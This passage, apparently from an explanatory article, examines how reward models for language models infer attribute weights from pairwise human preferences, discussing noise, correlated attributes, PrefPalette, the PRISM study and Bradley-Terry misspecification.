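where p is the prompt, a₁ is the response's level on the first attribute, w₁(p) is that attribute's weight for this prompt, and b(p) is a contribution from the prompt itself. Each term w₁(p)a₁ is a conditional score, with the prompt as the context. The table uses invented weights for two prompts. In both cases, the first response is one unit more accurate than the second, two units colder in tone and one unit longer.

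| Prompt | Weight of accuracy | Weight of warm tone | Weight of length | Log-odds for first response | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 75% |
| Request for a condolence note | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 − 1.6 − 0.1 = −1.4 | 20% |

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* averages five attributes with equal weights. This makes each attribute's contribution easy to see, but the weights are the designers' choice and cannot change with the prompt.

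### What cancels when two responses share a prompt

The table omits the term b(p) because it is the same for both responses and therefore cancels, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out.

In the kidney model, each patient has their own context. If the context attribute is the number of dependents, people can compare a patient with two dependents to a patient with none, and their choices show how much this difference matters to them. Language-model comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt, which is like only comparing patients with the same number of dependents. If a reward model gives 3 points to a poem written for one prompt and 5 to a recipe written for another, the comparisons provide no evidence that people would prefer the recipe.

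In the kidney model, a constant could move from one attribute's conditional scores to another's and make an attribute look more important than it was. When two responses share a prompt, all such constants cancel. The prompt is also clearly the context, since it is not an attribute of either response, whereas in the kidney model the context could be either dependents or life gain.

The formula still excludes interactions between attributes of the response. For example, a warm tone may help an accurate answer but make an inaccurate one seem manipulative, and weights that depend only on the prompt cannot represent this.

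### Larger weights or steadier judgments

People probably judge some prompts more consistently than others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise level, q(p). With attribute weights, the log-odds of choosing response x over response y become

( w₁(p)[a₁(x) − a₁(y)] + … + wₙ(p)[aₙ(x) − aₙ(y)] ) / q(p)

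Multiplying the weights and the noise level by the same positive number does not change any prediction, as in the comparison of Ann and Ben. Here the number can differ from prompt to prompt, so the choices determine only the ratios w₁(p)/q(p), …, wₙ(p)/q(p).

| Prompt | Weight of accuracy | Weight of tone | Noise | One unit more accurate | One unit warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question | 2 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
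| Career advice, if people care less | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| Career advice, if people judge less steadily | 2 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 62% |

The last two columns give the chance that people choose the better response. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two explanations for career advice. But a change in noise affects all the weights for a prompt equally. If accuracy counted for less in career advice and tone counted for more, noise alone could not explain it. (This assumes a logistic link. Kallus's method for learning an unknown link does not help, because it requires the same noise for every prompt.)

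The ambiguity affects training, though it doesn't change which response scores highest for a given prompt. Developers usually penalize a system for moving away from a reference model. With a penalty strength of 1, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by e raised to their score difference. A difference of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4. If the noise doubles, the fitted difference falls to 1 and the odds are multiplied by only 2.7. Training therefore changes the system less on prompts that people judge inconsistently, even if they care just as much about the answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that doubling the noise lowers the share of choices that agree with the true scores from 90 percent to 75 percent.

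Khorasani and colleagues show when information about the strength of preferences could separate noise from weights. In their model, each comparison has a known margin, which is subtracted from the score difference before dividing by the noise level, q. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a margin of 1. If we add the model's values for the first two pairs and subtract the value for the third, the unknown scores cancel and leave −(1 + 1 − 1)/q = −1/q, which gives the noise level. If the margin for A over C were 2, the result would be zero whatever the noise level. The noise level therefore cannot be determined if every margin is the difference between fixed numbers assigned to the two responses.

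Real data rarely meet this condition. The theorem assumes that the results of the subtraction and division are known, but people supply only a choice and a rough label for its strength. Most prompts in the paper's training data also have only one pair of responses, which is never enough. Khorasani and colleagues therefore predict the noise level from features of the prompt, but warn that the prediction may also reflect errors in their model. Differences in response length can distort it too. Their best system beat ordinary direct preference optimization in 68 percent of comparisons on one set of prompts when another reward model was used to score the responses. Their system also used preference strengths and corrected for length, so this figure does not show how much the noise estimate helped.

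*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise depend on the response as well, as in Thurstone's general law.

### PrefPalette

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) learned attributes and their weights from Reddit communities. They trained the attribute models on comments from 680 communities and tested the predictions in 45 of them. The options are human-written comments under the same post, not language-model responses, and the preferred comment is the one with more net votes. Of the 19 attributes, nine describe style, such as humor, politeness and verbosity, and ten are basic human values, such as security and tradition.

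To measure an attribute, Li and colleagues had a large language model rewrite comments at five levels of that attribute while changing as little else as possible. They then trained a small model to recognize which of two versions had more of it. This avoids the problem that attributes such as supportiveness and politeness tend to occur together in natural comments. The small models were right for 98 to 100 percent of new rewritten pairs. But the version with more of the attribute wins every training pair by construction, so the comparisons set no upper limit on the gaps between scores. A comment that scores 8 for humor is therefore not necessarily twice as funny as one that scores 4.

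The full model combines the attributes in a total score that we can write as

c + α₁v₁ + … + α₁₉v₁₉

Here c is a score based directly on the post and comment, vᵢ is a number derived from the model for attribute i, and the weights αᵢ are positive and add up to one. A network computes the weights from both the post and the comment. Two comments under the same post can therefore have different weights, which allows interactions that weights based only on the post would rule out.

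This flexibility makes the weights harder to interpret. A large weight on sarcasm doesn't show whether sarcasm helps or hurts, because vᵢ can be negative. Since the weights add up to one, a higher weight on one attribute leaves less for the others. The score c can also account for preferences that the attributes would otherwise explain. During training, Li and colleagues switched the attributes off increasingly often, up to 80 percent of the time, so that the finished model could predict without them.

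| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on later comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to choose | 57.9% | – |
| Dialog-RPT, a total score for each comment | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| ValueScope, which adds information about timing | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette with attribute scores added as text | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

Li and colleagues report a relative improvement of 46.6 percent over GPT-4o, or 27 percentage points. However, they only prompted GPT-4o, whereas the other methods learned from the communities' votes. Comparing their model with a version that lacks the attributes is a better measure of what the attributes add. That version reached 83.7 percent, 1.2 points less than the full model.

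Timing information made a larger difference, raising accuracy by 2.8 points over Dialog-RPT. Votes therefore seem to depend partly on when a comment appears, which is unrelated to how much people like its content.

Li and colleagues also checked some weights against the votes. In a history community where the model gave verbosity a high weight, longer comments did slightly better (a correlation of 0.12). In a community for animated images, where verbosity had a low weight, the correlation was −0.06. The signs agree with the model, but both correlations are weak.

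### Stated priorities and ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, to test whether people reward the attributes they say they care about. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models and compares only answers within the same conversation, so anything that raises or lowers all of a conversation's ratings equally cancels out.

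The study measured each attribute in three ways:

- A text measure counted features of the answer, such as phrases that express caution for safety, or numbers and capitalized words for factuality.
- A composite combined twelve text features according to how well they predicted people's impressions of the attribute.
- A profile recorded how strongly other participants had perceived the attribute in answers from the same language model.

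The main result is how much more participants rewarded an attribute they had rated as relatively important. The table gives the average effect in rating points for a one-standard-deviation increase in both stated importance and the attribute.

| Measure of the attribute | Extra rating points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Composite | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Profile from other people's impressions | 0.85 | 0.23 |

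Judging by the profiles, people reward what they say they value, at least to some extent. The text measures alone would lead to the opposite conclusion, but most of them were poor stand-ins for the attributes. For example, answers with more cautious phrases did not seem safer to participants. The difference between the two results does not prove that people think in terms of general impressions, because the profiles also average many people's judgments and so contain less random error.

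Length, which the survey never mentioned, was the strongest predictor of ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. People's written feedback revealed more about how much weight they gave length than their stated priorities did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

The weights also changed with the prompt. In conversations about controversial topics, the weight of length rose by 1.7 points and the weight of relevance to the prompt fell by 1.4. If people had merely judged these conversations less consistently or used more of the rating scale, both weights would have moved in the same direction, so the opposite changes are evidence that the relative weights depend on the prompt.

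### Attributes that rise and fall together

In the profiles, the seven attributes have an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 language models. If people find a model factual, they also tend to find it fluent, helpful and creative. Such data can show that people prefer better models without showing which attribute they care about.

Suppose that one response is ahead by 1.0 on accuracy and 0.9 on fluency. The table compares three people with different weights.

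| Weights of accuracy and fluency | Ahead by 1.0 and 0.9 | Ahead by 1.0, behind by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 and 1 | 87% | 50% |
| 0 and 2 | 86% | 12% |

If most pairs resemble the first column, the three people are hard to distinguish, and an analyst who mistakes one for another will still predict choices well. The mistake matters when a system trained on the scores starts to produce fluent but inaccurate answers, as in the last column. If all seven attributes correlated at exactly 0.92, estimating their separate weights would take about eleven times as much data as if they were uncorrelated. More ratings of the same 21 models would not lower the correlation.

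*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* includes two checks on this problem, which show that general quality doesn't explain the whole result. After the researchers removed the quality that all seven profiles share, people's priorities still had an effect, though it fell to 0.29 points. When they matched each priority with the profile of a different attribute, the average effect was −0.06.

Rewriting responses can break the correlation between attributes, and PrefPalette does this to train its attribute models. But it learns the attributes' weights from votes on ordinary comments, where the attributes are still correlated.

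### Personal weights

In PRISM, a few comparisons were not enough for an AI system to learn each person's own weights. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but averaged over all the text features, weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had a correlation of only about 0.02 with weights estimated from the other half. A model with the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8 percent of new pairs correctly. Adding the most useful kind of personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11 points.

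In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) build a personal model for each person. They start with 16 to 29 versions of a language model, each trained to do well on one attribute. They estimate the person's weights from pairwise choices, then use them to average the versions' parameters.

The choice model divides the weighted attribute differences by a noise level and requires the weights to sum to one. If the compared pairs vary enough, the choices determine both the weights and the noise level. But the constraint only fixes the units, like the rescaling in the UTA method. It does not distinguish someone who cares deeply about every attribute from someone who merely chooses consistently. The weights also cannot be negative, so the model needs a separate attribute for brevity to represent a person who dislikes long answers.

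The number of comparisons limits what the method can learn. With 29 attributes there are 28 free weights, and ten comparisons can inform at most ten independent combinations of them. Estimates of at least 18 other combinations depend on Shen and colleagues' starting assumptions. In simulations with 10 and 25 comparisons, their 90 percent intervals contained the true value about 89 percent of the time. Intervals based only on the starting assumptions contained it about as often and were about as wide.

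Shen and colleagues also rescale each pair so that the largest attribute difference equals 1. Suppose that A is one unit more accurate than B, B is one unit more accurate than C, and the responses are otherwise equal. Rescaling reduces the difference between A and C from 2 to 1, the same as in the other two pairs. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and the noise is 0.5, the more accurate response wins 77 percent of the time in every pair. A model that uses total scores and a strictly increasing link cannot produce this pattern, which also appeared in the simulated kidney decision-maker DM1. The fitted weights are therefore not the weights of an ordinary additive choice model.

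With 100 choices per person, the personal models beat an equal mixture of the versions in 92 percent of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77 percent for image captions and 64 percent for stories. Simpler estimates that used the choices without the starting assumptions won 72, 55 and 57 percent of comparisons with the main method, respectively. Language models simulated the people in all but one small trial, which had a single human judge. The results show that choices can steer a model toward a described preference, but are weak evidence that the weights describe what a real person values.

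### What the fit finds when no score is right

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar ask when a Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of comparisons. One sufficient condition is that, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two distributions. Suppose responses A, B and C make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of winners and 20, 30 and 50 percent of losers. A wins and B loses with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A beats B with odds of 3 to 1. Similarly, B beats C with odds of 5 to 1, and A beats C with odds of 15 to 1, which is the product of the other two odds, as the model requires. Each response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its share of winners to its share of losers.

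Conversely, if a Bradley-Terry model fits, some process of this kind would give the same choice probabilities, but the data may have arisen differently. The condition is doubtful when someone creates the winning response by editing the losing one, because the winner then depends on the loser. Even then, the model can fit every pair exactly with separate scores if each response appears in only one pair and no choice is certain.

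When no Bradley-Terry model matches the true choice probabilities, the fitted model approaches the closest one as data increase. The closest model has the lowest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often people compare it. In the following example, people choose A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time but are evenly split between A and C.

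| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True choices | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Fit if A–C is a tenth as common as each other pair | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Fit if all pairs are equally common | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| Fit if A–C is ten times as common | 51% | 51% | 52% |

The people are the same in every row, so the fitted scores differ only because the pairs differ. Two companies could collect unlimited data from the same users and still learn different scores if they showed those users different pairs.

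The paper confirmed the theorem in a simulation with two sets of choices that had the same closest Bradley-Terry model, although only one set followed it exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to that model for both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the other. The misfit may be small in practice, as it was in the Chatbot Arena votes, but that result covers only the pairs that people compared often.

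### Prediction and values

Records from a deployed system can show how well a reward model predicts new choices of the same kind, but they provide less evidence about other kinds of response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* trained four reward models of the same kind, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on general instructions. The model trained on similar instructions was right 82 percent of the time, while two models trained on data that emphasized safety reached 74 and 75 percent. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so these figures do not measure agreement with people.

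A model can also predict a choice for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that write a critique of two responses before choosing one, and compared their critiques with those of human judges. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same response as the humans, its critique was flawed 26 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a small open model. In mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. The difference is plausible because a random guess between two responses is right half the time, whereas a mathematics problem has many possible answers.

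A model could predict people's answers perfectly even if those answers did not express their values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some people answer without having an opinion, while others form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent judges changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The verdicts therefore depend on which judges are included, but this does not prove that the new verdicts are better, since the inconsistent judges may also have had different values.

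Consistency is not sufficient either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both may answer consistently, but an analyst who pools their ratings would mistake a difference in how they interpret the word for a difference in values. Pooling also hides real disagreement, as in the Moral Machine data.

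The weight of length in PRISM has two possible explanations. People may like long answers for their own sake, or they may want information and use length as a sign of it. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Both explanations predict high ratings for the long answers in the dataset, but only the first predicts that padding an answer with repetition would raise its rating. To distinguish them, a researcher could ask people to rate the same answer with and without padding, and then with and without additional facts at equal length.
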